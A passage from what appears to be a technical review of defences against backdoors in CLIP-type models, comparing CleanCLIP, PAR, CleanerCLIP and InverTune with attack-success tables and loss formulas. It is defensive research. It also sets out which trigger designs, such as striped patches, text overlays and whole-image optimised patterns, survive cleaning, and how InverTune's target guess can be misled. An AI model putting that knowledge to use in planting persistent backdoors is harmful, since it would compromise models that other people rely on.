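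The same paper tested poisoning without a trigger, where the attacker tries to make particular texts match the wrong class. After CleanCLIP, the new attack succeeded in 75.00% of cases and the older one in 45.83%. These percentages match 18 and 11 successes out of 24, so they may be based on very few test cases.

Bansal and colleagues tested only image triggers, so these results do not contradict theirs. But the results show that the text half of the unimodal loss is not enough to protect the text encoder. A low ASR for image triggers therefore does not establish that a model is protected against text triggers, which matters when users can submit their own text.

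### Figures that are probably not new measurements

Some later papers list CleanCLIP results that look like reruns but add little evidence. *Robust Defense Strategies for Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (Hossain, Sajeeda and colleagues, 2025) lists an ASR of 17% and an accuracy of 57% for OpenAI's model, exactly as in the 2023 paper. For the CC3M model it lists 10.60% and 18.10%, where the original has 10.46% and 18.10%. Its target class was "umbrella", while the 2023 paper used "banana". A rerun with a different target would be unlikely to match the old results so closely, so these results are almost certainly copied.

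It is less clear whether the CleanCLIP results in *When Modalities Fail to Tango* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) come from a new run. The paper compares CleanCLIP with other defences on nine attacks and reports an average attack success rate of 19.74% after cleaning. Chen, Li and colleagues write that they re-implemented the defences with the official code, but their figures for BadNet (17.13%), Blended (18.43%) and BadCLIP (89.60%) match those in *BadCLIP++* after rounding.

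Chen and colleagues' label-consistent figures are also strange. Their ASR before cleaning is 83.58%, the same as in the 2023 paper, although the 2023 model had 19% accuracy and theirs has 58%. Their ASR after cleaning is 0.01%, but in the 2023 paper CleanCLIP left 11.08% for this attack, and 0.01% came from using both losses during pretraining. They may have measured some of the other attacks themselves, such as one with a different hidden pattern in each image (4.13%), but their table is too uncertain to count as independent confirmation.

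### Why the numbers differ

How the attacker planted the backdoor probably explains much of the difference between the 2023 results for plain fine-tuning and the later ones. Bansal and colleagues' small models learned their backdoors over about 1.5 million updates, and the cleaning used about 1% as many updates at a fiftieth of the learning rate. In Wang and colleagues' main experiment, the attacker's fine-tuning took about 39,000 updates at a learning rate of $10^{-6}$ for four of the six attacks. The cleaning then used twice as many updates at 4.5 times the rate, so it is not surprising that further training on clean pairs could undo more of the attack.

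Backdoors planted by fine-tuning are still not easy for CleanCLIP to remove. The BadNet ASR on OpenAI's ResNet-50 stayed between 14.5% and 22%, compared with about 10% for the small model trained from scratch. A strong model has more accuracy to lose, so the defender cannot raise the learning rate as freely. Verma and colleagues, for example, got the ASR of an OpenAI model down to 5%, but the model lost 17% of its accuracy.

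The learning rate also affects how fair a comparison is. Verma and colleagues searched over dozens of values, while Wang and colleagues used one value for both encoders and all six attacks. Wang and colleagues also do not report raising the unimodal weight for the run on 20,000 images, although Bansal and colleagues recommend this when clean data is scarce. Better tuning might have improved CleanCLIP's results on that run somewhat, but only a large improvement would have made a difference against BadNet.

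CleanCLIP's results vary with the image encoder, but neither ViT-B/32 nor ResNet-50 was consistently easier to clean. In tests by Singh and colleagues, CleanCLIP left a lower ASR on ViT-B/32 than on ResNet-50 for BadNet, Blended and BadCLIP. In tests by Wang and colleagues, ViT-B/32 had the higher ASR for BadNet, SIG and BadCLIP. The two sets of results may differ partly because Singh and colleagues' ViT-B/32 backdoors were weaker before cleaning.

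The choice of clean data affects accuracy as well as the ASR. Fine-tuning on CC3M lowered the ImageNet accuracy of ViT-B/32 in all the tests by Wang and colleagues. When they trained with the multimodal loss alone on the 20,000 ImageNet images, accuracy rose by about two points, to 62.66% for the BadCLIP model and 63.39% for the BadVision model, but the backdoors remained. Those images come from the same collection as the test images, so the gain is little evidence of better accuracy on other tasks.

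Chance may account for some of the smaller differences. Wang and colleagues report two runs that appear to use the same procedure to clean the BadVision model, training with the multimodal loss alone on 20,000 ImageNet images. One left an ASR of 82.89% and the other 73.87%. If nothing else differed, a nine-point gap between single runs of two methods is not enough to rank them.

Most of these measurements come from researchers promoting their own defence or attack, who had little reason to spend time tuning CleanCLIP. *Neural Antidote* (2025), which tests a rival defence against seven attacks, says it includes CleanCLIP to "better reveal the superiority of our proposed method". Singh and colleagues made their comparison somewhat fairer by setting their own method to reach about the same clean accuracy as CleanCLIP on one of their test models.

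There is little sign that this bias distorted the results for simple triggers. On OpenAI's ResNet-50 with BadNet, the rival groups found an ASR between 14.5% and 22%, and the CleanCLIP paper reported 17%. Bias is a greater concern for the largest failures, such as the ASR of 99.79% for BadNet after cleaning with ImageNet images and 99.98% for *BadCLIP++*. Each of these results comes from a single group with a competing method or attack, and nobody without such an interest has repeated them.

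## Why the unimodal loss weakens the trigger

The clean batches used in CleanCLIP contain no triggered images, so neither loss directly rewards the model for ignoring the trigger. Adding the unimodal loss still lowered the attack success rate (ASR) in most of the experiments. Researchers have proposed three explanations:

- Independence. Bansal and colleagues argue that training each encoder on its own kind of data breaks the link between a pattern in images and a word in captions.
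- Overlap. Singh and colleagues argue that the altered copies teach the image encoder to ignore certain changes, and that it then also ignores triggers that resemble those changes.
- Drift. For triggers that don't resemble the altered copies, Singh and colleagues argue that the backdoor weakens only because the weights move away from their poisoned values. Clean pairs keep the model's ordinary abilities alive during this movement, but nothing in them maintains the backdoor.

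The answer affects how far a defender can trust the procedure. If overlap is the main cause, success depends on whether the augmentations happen to resemble a trigger nobody has seen. If drift is the main cause, the learning rate matters more than the augmentations, and the unimodal loss may not be worth adding.

### Independence and the distance between embeddings

CleanCLIP moves triggered images most of the way back towards their originals. Bansal and colleagues measured this on 500 ImageNet photographs with the Blended trigger. For each photograph they computed

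$$
d = 2 - 2\cos\theta
$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the embeddings of the photograph and its triggered copy. Because both embeddings have length one, $d$ is their squared distance, and the cosine is $1 - d/2$.

| Model | Average $d$ | Cosine | ASR for Blended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never poisoned | 0.40 | 0.80 | not reported |
| Poisoned | 1.62 | 0.19 | 99.45% |
| After CleanCLIP | 0.57 | 0.715 | 9.8% |
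| After supervised fine-tuning | 0.71 | 0.645 | 0% |

Even the never-poisoned model has a distance of 0.4, because noise over the whole image changes the encoder's input. CleanCLIP closes about 86% of the gap between the poisoned model and this baseline. The 9.8% of images on which the attack still succeeds could account for most of the remaining gap. If they had stayed at 1.62, the others would average about 0.46.

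Distance does not predict the ASR, however. Supervised fine-tuning left triggered images farther from their originals than CleanCLIP did, yet its ASR was 0%. One reason is that the two ASRs come from different tests. After supervised fine-tuning, a newly trained classifier assigns the label without using captions. The linear probe showed that a new classifier doesn't remove a backdoor by itself, but the 0% ASR doesn't measure how close the triggered images still are to the banana caption.

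The direction of the shift also matters. A trigger succeeds if it brings the image closer to the target caption than to any other caption, and this may not take a large move. In the ViT-B/32 models that Wang and colleagues tested, images with the BadVision trigger kept an average cosine of 0.548 with their originals, but the ASR was 99.56%. After their own defence, the average cosine was 0.817 for BadVision and 0.993 for BadCLIP, and the ASR was below 1% for both. (They report plain rather than squared distances, so only the cosines are comparable with the table above.)

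Bansal and colleagues also found that the distance between triggered images and real banana photographs fell from 1.5 to 0.5 after CleanCLIP. The distance fell because the triggered images had moved in among the clean images, where the banana photographs had always been, so the drop doesn't imply a stronger backdoor. The value of 0.5 is odd, though, because it puts triggered images closer to bananas than to their own originals. The paper doesn't explain the calculation, which may use the distance between group averages rather than between individual images.

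These measurements show that the image encoder changed, but not that independence caused the change. Overlap or drift would shorten the distances too. The run with the unimodal loss alone is somewhat better evidence, since it nearly eliminated all four backdoors without ever comparing an image with a caption. But the models also lost much of their accuracy in that run, so drift could explain that result as well.

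The argument for independence doesn't depend on what the trigger looks like, so if it were the whole explanation, a striped patch should be about as easy to remove as a noise patch.

### Structured triggers

Singh and colleagues kept the BadNet and Blended attacks but replaced their random noise with structured triggers:

- BadNet-Stripes is a patch of coloured stripes, each one pixel wide. The patch measures 16 by 16 pixels, about the same as the usual noise patch.
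- Blended-Stripes spreads such stripes over the whole image, mixed in at only 3%.
- Blended-Triangles covers the image with small, low-contrast triangles, mixed in at 15%.
- Blended-Text prints the word "Watermarked" across the image in half-transparent red.

The table gives the ASR for zero-shot ImageNet classification. ViT-L/14 is a larger OpenAI model, and SigLIP is similar to CLIP but trained with a different contrastive loss. The last column shows PAR (Perturb and Recover), Singh and colleagues' own method, which pushes the model's embeddings away from those of the poisoned model during fine-tuning.

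| Model | Trigger | ASR before | ASR after CleanCLIP | ASR after PAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | BadNet-Stripes | 99.8% | 62.3% | 42.4% |
| ResNet-50 | Blended-Stripes | 95.6% | 61.8% | 0.1% |
| ResNet-50 | Blended-Triangles | 85.7% | 48.7% | 10.3% |
| ResNet-50 | Blended-Text | 95.6% | 42.4% | 18.1% |
| ViT-B/32 | BadNet-Stripes | 99.1% | 86.8% | 50.1% |
| ViT-B/32 | Blended-Stripes | 99.8% | 15.2% | 0.1% |
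| ViT-B/32 | Blended-Triangles | 99.7% | 91.4% | 15.9% |
| ViT-B/32 | Blended-Text | 99.8% | 62.9% | 37.3% |
| ViT-L/14 | BadNet-Stripes | 100% | 84.5% | 0.0% |
| ViT-L/14 | Blended-Text | 99.3% | 83.4% | 17.0% |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | BadNet-Stripes | 99.8% | 56.8% | 36.6% |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | Blended-Text | 99.4% | 87.6% | 30.9% |

CleanCLIP left an ASR above 40% in every row but one. With the same settings on ResNet-50, it had reduced the noise patch's ASR to 14.5%. The noise patch and the striped patch had almost the same ASR before cleaning (99.2% and 99.8%), and both models had 53.0% accuracy afterward. Changing the pattern inside the patch therefore changed the ASR after cleaning by about 48 points.

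Results were similar for retrieval on COCO, where CleanCLIP left an attack success rate of 76.0% for Blended-Stripes on ResNet-50 and 98.5% for Blended-Triangles on ViT-B/32. Two-dimensional plots of the embeddings are consistent with these results. After CleanCLIP, images with the noise patch mixed evenly with clean images, while images with stripes still formed a separate group.

This is strong evidence against independence as a complete explanation. It also counts against drift as a complete explanation, unless some backdoors need much more drift than others.

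### Overlap between the edits and the trigger

To lower the image half of the unimodal loss, the encoder has to give similar embeddings to an image and an altered copy of it, such as one with stronger contrast. An encoder that learns to ignore one kind of change may also ignore similar ones. If the trigger is similar enough to the changes used in training, adding it to an image will no longer change the embedding much, even though the cleaning data doesn't contain the trigger.

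Singh and colleagues tested this by adding stripes to CleanCLIP's image edits and repeating the cleaning on two ResNet-50 models.

| Trigger | Stripes among the edits | Clean accuracy | ASR, classification | ASR, retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blended-Stripes | no | 53.1% | 61.8% | 76.0% |
| Blended-Stripes | yes | 53.3% | 0.1% | 1.4% |
| Blended-Text | no | 53.3% | 42.4% | 32.5% |
| Blended-Text | yes | 52.9% | 34.6% | 27.2% |

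The new edit removed the striped backdoor but barely affected the text backdoor. Since the loss, the data and the training schedule stayed the same, this is the clearest evidence that the choice of edits can determine whether a backdoor is removed. It doesn't show how closely an edit has to match the trigger. Singh and colleagues say they added the trigger itself to the edits, so the encoder probably saw something very close to the actual backdoor pattern.

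Wang and colleagues provide related evidence from their own defence, which trains the encoder to give a perturbed image the same embedding as the original. The defence uses two perturbations, a faint one across the whole image and a patch, and optimises both to move the embedding as far as possible. They removed each perturbation in turn and measured the ASR on ViT-B/32.

| Perturbations in training | ASR, BadCLIP (a patch) | ASR, BadVision (whole image) |
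|---|---|---|
| Neither | 99.90% | 73.87% |
| Patch only | 0.31% | 36.63% |
| Whole image only | 99.84% | 0.97% |
| Both | 0.82% | 0.63% |

Training with patches removed the patch backdoor, and training with whole-image patterns removed the whole-image backdoor. The match did not have to be exact. The BadCLIP trigger is 16 by 16 pixels, but training patches of 32 by 32 left a lower ASR (0.82%) than patches of 16 by 16 (6.64%). However, these perturbations exploit the poisoned encoder's weaknesses, which AutoAugment's fixed edits can't do, so the experiment supports the general idea of overlap more than it explains CleanCLIP.

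A larger unimodal weight should help only if the edits overlap with the trigger, and the available results fit this. For Blended noise, Bansal and colleagues found that the ASR fell with each increase in the weight from 0.5 to 8. For BadNet-Stripes, Singh and colleagues raised the weight as high as 1,000, and the ASR stayed roughly constant, even at weights that reduced clean accuracy. The drop in accuracy shows that the unimodal loss was still changing the model, so the ASR didn't stay flat just because the loss had fallen to zero. However, the two experiments used different models as well as different triggers, so the comparison is only suggestive.

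### Does AutoAugment contain noise?

None of the ten operations in AutoAugment's standard ImageNet recipe adds noise or pastes in a patch. This is a problem for the overlap explanation from Singh and colleagues, who suggest that CleanCLIP removes random-noise triggers because AutoAugment includes random noise.

A weaker form of the explanation might still be right. Sharpening an image strengthens its fine grain, and posterizing creates small artificial steps in colour. Both could make the encoder less sensitive to fine texture, and so to noise. Rotating and slanting shift pixels, somewhat as WaNet's warp does, and CleanCLIP removed WaNet almost completely. These links are guesses, because nobody has tested them by leaving out one operation at a time.

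They are also guesses that can fit almost any result, because Singh and colleagues don't define a measure of how much an edit and a trigger overlap. For example, SIG's trigger is highly structured, with regular stripes over the whole image, but in the experiments of Wang and colleagues CleanCLIP reduced its ASR to 1.18% on ResNet-50, while the BadNet patch kept an ASR of 21.95%. Saying that SIG's light and dark bands resemble a change in brightness would explain its low ASR only after the fact.

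Some results vary even though the edits and the trigger stay the same:

- The target class matters. After CleanCLIP, BadNet-Stripes had an ASR of 37.7% with "refrigerator" as the target, 62.3% with "banana" and 72.9% with "strawberry".
- The amount of poison matters. Halving the poisoning rate to 0.25% lowered the remaining ASR for BadNet-Stripes from 62.3% to about 40%.
- The encoder matters. Blended-Stripes was harder to remove than Blended-Triangles on ResNet-50, but far easier on ViT-B/32 (15.2% against 91.4%).

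Overlap alone cannot explain these differences. The strength of the backdoor and where the model stores it also seem to affect the outcome.

### Drift away from the poisoned weights

A backdoor depends on particular weights, and fine-tuning changes weights. The multimodal loss corrects changes that harm the matching of clean images and captions, but it is never computed on triggered images, so it doesn't correct damage to the backdoor. If the weights change enough, the backdoor should fade regardless of which loss is used.

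The simplest support for this view is that plain fine-tuning removed the backdoor almost completely in three of the twelve cases that Wang and colleagues tested, which left almost nothing for the unimodal loss to remove.

Singh and colleagues found more support when they tuned CleanCLIP on their ResNet-50 model, which had been backdoored with BadNet-Stripes. Before cleaning, the model had an accuracy of 57.6% and an attack success rate (ASR) of 99.8%.

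| Learning rate | Epochs | Batch size | Clean accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1\times10^{-5}$ | 5 | 256 | 55.5% | 89.1% |
| $2\times10^{-5}$ | 5 | 512 | 54.6% | 79.3% |
| $2\times10^{-5}$ | 5 | 256 | 53.0% | 62.3% |
| $2\times10^{-5}$ | 10 | 256 | 49.7% | 33.0% |
| $3\times10^{-5}$ | 5 | 256 | 49.8% | 16.8% |

The more accuracy the model lost, the more of the backdoor disappeared, with one exception in the last two rows. Singh and colleagues conclude that CleanCLIP can remove this backdoor only by damaging the original model, and that the unimodal loss contributes nothing. The table doesn't fully support the second conclusion, because they did not run plain fine-tuning at the same learning rates. The unimodal loss could still have helped at the higher ones.

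Their weight experiment also complicates the conclusion, because very large weights on the unimodal loss damaged the model without lowering the ASR. Damaging the model is therefore not enough to lower the ASR, and the direction in which its parameters move must matter too. Either way, the damage is a practical problem. *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition* (Abdelraheem, Favero and colleagues, 2025) also notes that removing backdoors by fine-tuning can often harm performance on unrelated tasks.

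### PAR as a test of drift

PAR looks like a direct test because it deliberately moves the model away from its poisoned state and doesn't use AutoAugment. Its ASR was lower than CleanCLIP's for every structured trigger in the table. On ResNet-50 and ViT-B/32, the two methods ended with similar clean accuracy, so greater damage to the model doesn't explain PAR's lower ASR there. On ViT-L/14, PAR lowered clean accuracy by about three points more than CleanCLIP did.

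But PAR changes more than the amount of drift. It adds random noise to half of its training images and covers a small patch in half of them. These edits resemble the standard Blended and BadNet triggers more closely than anything in AutoAugment does, so their overlap with the triggers could explain part of PAR's success. Singh and colleagues tested each edit alone against Blended-Stripes on ResNet-50, but they report no run with both edits removed. PAR left an ASR of 18.7% with covered patches alone and 0.2% with noise alone. The stripes are so faint that an encoder trained to ignore strong noise could well ignore them too.

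PAR also uses a different learning-rate schedule from CleanCLIP. With CleanCLIP's schedule, PAR left an attack success rate of 25.4% for Blended-Stripes and 51.5% for BadNet-Stripes, compared with 61.8% and 62.3% for CleanCLIP. The BadNet-Stripes gap of only 11 points is weak evidence because it compares single runs, and three repeats of PAR on that trigger with its normal schedule had a standard deviation of 6.1 points.

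Moving embeddings does not necessarily remove a backdoor. If both encoders rotated all their embeddings in the same way, every embedding would end up far from its old position, but the similarities between images and captions would stay the same, so the backdoor would work exactly as before. PAR's low ASRs show that its training does something more useful than such a rotation, but "distance from the poisoned model" doesn't describe what that is.

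### Evidence that drift is not enough

Verma and colleagues tried learning rates high enough for the weights to drift a long way, but plain fine-tuning still lowered the ASR only with a large drop in accuracy. CleanCLIP avoided that drop on ResNet-50 models trained from scratch with the multimodal loss alone. If drift were the only cause of the lower ASR, adding the unimodal loss should not have improved this trade-off.

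Plain fine-tuning did succeed on OpenAI's models, but the attackers had planted those backdoors by brief fine-tuning, which is easier to undo. A backdoor that forms throughout pretraining probably depends on weights that clean images also use. Drift may therefore explain most of the removal in OpenAI's models, and the unimodal loss most of it in models backdoored during pretraining.

Verma and colleagues also tried to cause drift deliberately in a model that CleanCLIP had failed to clean. The model had been pretrained on six million pairs with both losses. They used shrink and perturb, which multiplies all the weights by a factor below one and adds random noise. From 75 versions of the model, they chose the most accurate one with an ASR below 15% and fine-tuned it on 100,000 clean pairs at eight learning rates. No run removed the backdoor while preserving accuracy. Strong penalties on large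 weights, which also force the weights to move, failed too.

These experiments show that random movement followed by clean training can't repair the hardest models. They don't rule out drift in the easier models, on which Verma and colleagues did not try these techniques.

Models pretrained with both losses are very hard to clean, which is another clue to why the unimodal loss weakens the trigger. The reason is probably not a lack of new training signal, because adding a deep-clustering loss did not help when Verma and colleagues tried it. It failed even with labels from a SigLIP model with 83% accuracy on ImageNet, far better than a defender could normally expect from clustering.

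A better explanation is that this backdoor formed while the encoder was already learning to ignore AutoAugment's edits, so it must depend on features that those edits leave intact. More training with the same edits would then have little effect on it. This explanation fits the results, but it is an inference, since nobody has compared the features that the two kinds of model use.

### Where the backdoor sits in the encoder

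*A Closer Look at Backdoor Attacks on CLIP* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) traced backdoors to individual parts of the image encoder. The paper wrote each image's embedding as a sum of contributions from the attention heads and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) in every layer. In a vision transformer, attention heads pass information between squares of the image, while MLPs process each square separately.

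In *A Closer Look at Backdoor Attacks on CLIP*, patch triggers mainly affected attention heads, concentrated in the last layer, while patterns spread over the whole image mainly affected the MLPs. This may explain how one cleaning run can remove one backdoor and leave another. If cleaning mostly changes the MLPs, a backdoor in the last layer's attention heads could survive. The relevant measure of drift would then be how far the affected parts move.

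Clean matches may usually outlast the backdoor because they are broader. *Test-Time Poisoned Sample Detection by Exploiting Shallow Malicious Matching in Backdoored CLIP* reports that clean images match many rewordings of their caption, while poisoned images match the attacker's text only shallowly. A small shift in the embeddings could therefore break the poisoned matches and leave the clean ones in place. That would favour drift as the explanation, although it doesn't explain why stripes survive a shift that removes noise.

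### An experiment that would separate the explanations

The missing experiment would vary both the edits and the trigger. It would start with several models that differ only in their trigger, such as a noise overlay, a striped overlay and a text overlay. Each model would go through CleanCLIP several times, with a different single edit each time. Plain fine-tuning would be the control. The table shows the results to expect if only one of the explanations were true.

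| Edit in the altered copies | If independence is the cause | If overlap is the cause | If drift is the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontal flip | all three backdoors weaken | no gain over plain fine-tuning | no gain over plain fine-tuning |
| Added noise | all three weaken | mainly the noise backdoor weakens | no gain over plain fine-tuning |
| Added stripes | all three weaken | mainly the striped backdoor weakens | no gain over plain fine-tuning |

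Fine-tuning with two losses may move the weights farther than plain fine-tuning does, and could look better for that reason alone. To rule this out, researchers would need to try several learning rates for each method and compare runs with the same clean accuracy and a similar distance from the poisoned weights. The added noise and stripes should also differ from the trigger's own pattern, so that the test measures the effect of similarity rather than of training directly on the trigger.

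The stripes test by Singh and colleagues already fills two of the nine cells, and both results support the overlap explanation. The noise row would be the most informative addition, because it would show whether CleanCLIP's success against the standard triggers can come from edits that resemble them. Each cell would need at least three runs, given how much the ASR varied between repeats of PAR. This would take only modest work, since Bansal and colleagues have published their code and models, as have Singh and colleagues.

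## Modified versions and other ways to clean the model

Since 2024, researchers have proposed several replacements for CleanCLIP. CleanerCLIP adds deliberately wrong captions. PAR drops the unimodal loss and pushes the model away from its poisoned state. InverTune reconstructs a trigger and retrains the neurons that respond to it, and GARD searches for the image changes that disturb the model most. The researchers tested these methods almost entirely on public models they had poisoned by fine-tuning. None of them tested a method on a model pretrained with a unimodal loss, the kind on which CleanCLIP does worst.

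### CleanerCLIP: captions that are wrong on purpose

Xun, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *CleanerCLIP*, argue that CleanCLIP's caption edits change the meaning too little to break a strong link between a trigger and a target class. Their method makes two short captions from a clean one:

- The factual caption keeps the core of the original. A parser picks out the subject, the object, the relation between them and sometimes their adjectives. "A brown dog runs along a sandy beach at sunset" might become "brown dog runs along sandy beach".
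- The counterfactual caption replaces either the adjectives, the relation or the nouns, chosen at random. The result might be "brown dog repairs sandy beach" or "brown teapot runs along sandy ladder".

The new words come from lists of 3,000 terms, compiled with WordNet and ChatGPT. Words of all three kinds can be replaced because the defender doesn't know which kind the attacker used.

Write $u_i$ for the embedding of image $i$, and $p_i$ and $n_i$ for those of its factual and counterfactual captions. With $K$ images, the image-to-text half of the added loss is

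$$
-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\log\frac{\exp(u_i\cdot p_i/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}\exp(u_i\cdot p_j/\tau)+\sum_{k=1}^{K}\exp(u_i\cdot n_k/\tau)}
$$

and the other half matches captions to images in the same way. Each image has to match its factual caption better than a caption that differs in only a word or two. The temperature is 0.3 by default. Xun and colleagues add this loss to CleanCLIP's full loss, so the random caption edits stay in place as well.

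They cleaned OpenAI's ResNet-50 model with 500,000 pairs from CC3M.

| Attack | ASR before | ASR after CleanCLIP | ASR after CleanerCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet | 91.28% | 1.88% | 0.45% |
| Blended | 68.7% | 13.29% | 12.84% |
| SIG | 80.08% | 10.06% | 1.41% |
| WaNet | 91.83% | 0.53% | 0.15% |
| SSBA, a different hidden pattern in each image | 50.08% | 3.87% | 1.06% |
| BadCLIP | 99.27% | 69.87% | 17.85% |

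CleanerCLIP's large gain over CleanCLIP was against BadCLIP, while the result against Blended hardly changed. Its clean accuracy was 1.3 points lower than CleanCLIP's for BadCLIP and within 0.2 points of it for the other attacks.

The new treatment adds little computation because only a sample of the captions gets it in each epoch. Xun and colleagues used 1,000 pairs for most attacks and 3,000 for BadCLIP. A real defender can't choose the number based on the attack, but always using 3,000 seems safe, since accuracy in their BadCLIP tests was almost the same with 1,000 pairs as with 3,000.

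*InverTune* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) reran both methods and found a similar gain on the same encoder. BadCLIP's ASR was 21.16% after CleanerCLIP and 75.17% after CleanCLIP. On ViT-B/32, however, the ASR was still 64.60% after CleanerCLIP. CleanerCLIP is a reasonable upgrade for someone who already runs CleanCLIP on a ResNet, but a poor choice for ViT-B/32.

### PAR: moving away from the poisoned model

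PAR, from Singh and colleagues, keeps a frozen copy of the poisoned model for comparison. Write $u_j$ and $v_j$ for the current embeddings of image $j$ and its caption, and $u_j^P$ and $v_j^P$ for their embeddings in the frozen copy. The average squared distances in a batch are

$$
S_u=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\lVert u_j-u_j^P\rVert^2,\qquad S_v=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\lVert v_j-v_j^P\rVert^2
$$

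and the loss is

$$
\mathcal{L}_{\text{PAR}}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{CLIP}}-\tfrac12\left(\mathbb{1}[S_u\le s]\,S_u+\mathbb{1}[S_v\le s]\,S_v\right)
$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{CLIP}}$ is the multimodal loss and $s$ is a threshold. The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. Because of the minus sign, training lowers the loss by moving embeddings away from their poisoned values. Once the average distance passes the threshold, the term switches off and only the multimodal loss remains. It switches on again if a later batch falls back below the threshold.

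Singh and colleagues set the threshold at 2.15, which corresponds to an average cosine of about −0.08, so PAR pushes the embeddings slightly past perpendicular to their old positions. The model can still classify if the image and caption embeddings move together.

PAR's standard run uses 250,000 clean pairs for ten epochs, with a learning rate that starts at $3\times10^{-5}$, three times CleanCLIP's default, and then decreases. With these settings, PAR did better than CleanCLIP against most of the older triggers on ResNet-50. Its ASR was 6.3% for the BadNet noise patch (compared with 14.5% for CleanCLIP), 0.0% for Blended (compared with 19.5%) and 30.4% for BadCLIP (compared with 40.1%).

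Some triggers remain hard to remove. The striped patch, BadNet-Stripes, still worked on 42.4% of images with ResNet-50. Raising the threshold weakens the attack only gradually. On ViT-B/32, raising it to 2.3 lowered the attack success rate for that trigger from 50.1% to 40.6% and reduced clean accuracy by about two points.

A cleaned model can remain much more vulnerable to the backdoor in retrieval than in classification. After PAR was applied to a ViT-B/32 model backdoored with the triangle overlay, the attack still succeeded 91.5% of the time in COCO retrieval, compared with 15.9% in classification.

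PAR needs a fairly large clean set. With 50,000 pairs instead of 250,000, the ASR for BadNet-Stripes on ResNet-50 was still 76.8% after cleaning, and clean accuracy was nearly five points lower. PAR still seems to work when the clean set contains some poisoned pairs, at least for an easy trigger. With 50 poisoned pairs among the 250,000, the ASR for Blended-Stripes was 10.7%, up from 0.1%.

The formula does not rule out that a model moving away from one poisoned state could end up in another. To test this, Singh and colleagues planted Blended-Stripes again in a model that PAR had cleaned, then ran PAR a second time. The ASR fell from 98.0% to 0.1%, so the model did not return to its original backdoor. Over the whole sequence, however, its accuracy dropped from 58.6% to 48.2%.

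### Cleaning with synthetic pairs

For defenders who have no real image-text pairs they can trust, Singh and colleagues also ran PAR on SynthCLIP, a public dataset of images generated by text-to-image models. The table shows ViT-B/32 models.

| Trigger | Cleaning pairs | Clean accuracy | ASR, classification | ASR, COCO retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet-Stripes | 250,000 real | 54.4% | 50.1% | 53.5% |
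| BadNet-Stripes | 250,000 synthetic | 50.0% | 15.9% | 22.6% |
| BadNet-Stripes | 500,000 synthetic | 48.0% | 3.7% | 8.8% |
| Blended-Text | 250,000 real | 56.1% | 37.3% | 45.4% |
| Blended-Text | 250,000 synthetic | 49.5% | 5.9% | 15.1% |
| Blended-Text | 500,000 synthetic | 49.3% | 5.2% | 11.0% |

Synthetic pairs removed far more of the backdoor than real ones, but ImageNet accuracy was four to seven points lower. Some of the improvement may come from the greater change to the model, but probably not all of it, because the higher threshold on real pairs lowered the attack success rate much less for each point of accuracy lost.

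The trade-off looks better for retrieval. Clean accuracy on COCO stayed about the same or rose slightly, which Singh and colleagues attribute to SynthCLIP's better captions. A defender who mainly needs image search could reasonably try synthetic pairs first. Singh and colleagues did not run CleanCLIP on synthetic pairs, so these results don't show whether CleanCLIP would also benefit from them.

### InverTune: reconstructing a trigger

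InverTune tries to identify the backdoor before removing it. Sun and colleagues published it in 2026 at NDSS, a computer-security conference. The details and scores below are from their 2025 version.

1. Guess the target class. The method searches for one disturbance that makes the model misclassify as many images as possible, without aiming at any class. It then picks the class whose share of the predictions grew most. In a BadCLIP model with "mushroom" as the target, mushroom predictions rose from 6 to 48,623 out of 50,000.
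2. Reconstruct a trigger. The method looks for a pattern $t$ and a mask $m$ that turn an image $x$ into $\tilde{x}=m\odot t+(1-m)\odot x$, where $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. The altered image should match the guessed class's caption, while extra penalties keep the mask small and the image and its embedding close to the original.
3. Retrain the affected neurons. The method finds the layers that react most strongly to the reconstructed trigger, sorts their neurons into two groups by how much they react, and changes only the more sensitive group.

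The last step lowers

$$
\sum_{i\in C}\big(a_i(x)-a_i(\tilde{x})\big)^2+\beta\,\big(s(x)-s_0(x)\big)^2
$$

where $C$ is the sensitive group and $a_i$ is the activation of neuron $i$. The current model gives the image and its caption a similarity of $s(x)$, and the model before tuning gave them $s_0(x)$. The first part makes the neurons respond alike with and without the trigger, and the second protects ordinary matching. Sun and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.5. When they set it to zero, clean accuracy collapsed to 0.12%, about the level of random guessing.

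The reconstructed triggers don't have to look like the attacker's for the repair to work. Their ASR on the poisoned models was between 76% and 91%, which was enough. When Sun and colleagues skipped reconstruction and tuned on the disturbance from step 1, the average ASR over six attacks after tuning was 53%, compared with 0.13% for the full method.

InverTune used 50,000 ImageNet images, although its tuning step needs only 64. On ResNet-50, it reduced ASR to between 0.02% and 1.02% for six attacks. It lowered BadCLIP's ASR from 98.36% to 0.49%, while CleanCLIP lowered it only to 75.17% with ten times as much clean data. Accuracy after InverTune was between 53.5% and 56.1%, mostly a few points higher than after CleanCLIP.

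Wang and colleagues confirmed that InverTune left attack success rates (ASRs) at 10% or less for five of their six attacks. The exception was BadVision, whose trigger covers the whole image. Its ASR after InverTune was 55.70% on ViT-B/32 and 33.45% on ResNet-50.

Wang and colleagues traced the failure to InverTune's guess of the target in step 1. InverTune makes this guess by disturbing images with a local patch, and on BadVision it guessed "maraca" when the true target was "mushroom". In a controlled test, they replaced BadCLIP's patch with an optimised pattern over the whole image. InverTune then guessed "screen" instead of "banana" and left an ASR of 72.62%, compared with 3.45% when it was given the correct target.

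InverTune can work against triggers that cover the whole image, since it reduced the success rates of two such attacks, Blended and SIG, to below 10%. It seems to be at risk from optimised patterns whose target class the patch search misses. A defender who already knows the target class from another detector could avoid that risk by giving the class to InverTune.

### GARD: searching for the edits

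*Adversarial Backdoor Defense in CLIP* (2024) replaces CleanCLIP's fixed image edits with edits chosen to disturb the model. It reports an attack success rate about 54 percentage points lower than CleanCLIP's against BadCLIP, but only 9 to 11 points lower against BadNet and Blended. GARD, from Wang and colleagues, searches for two kinds of edit.

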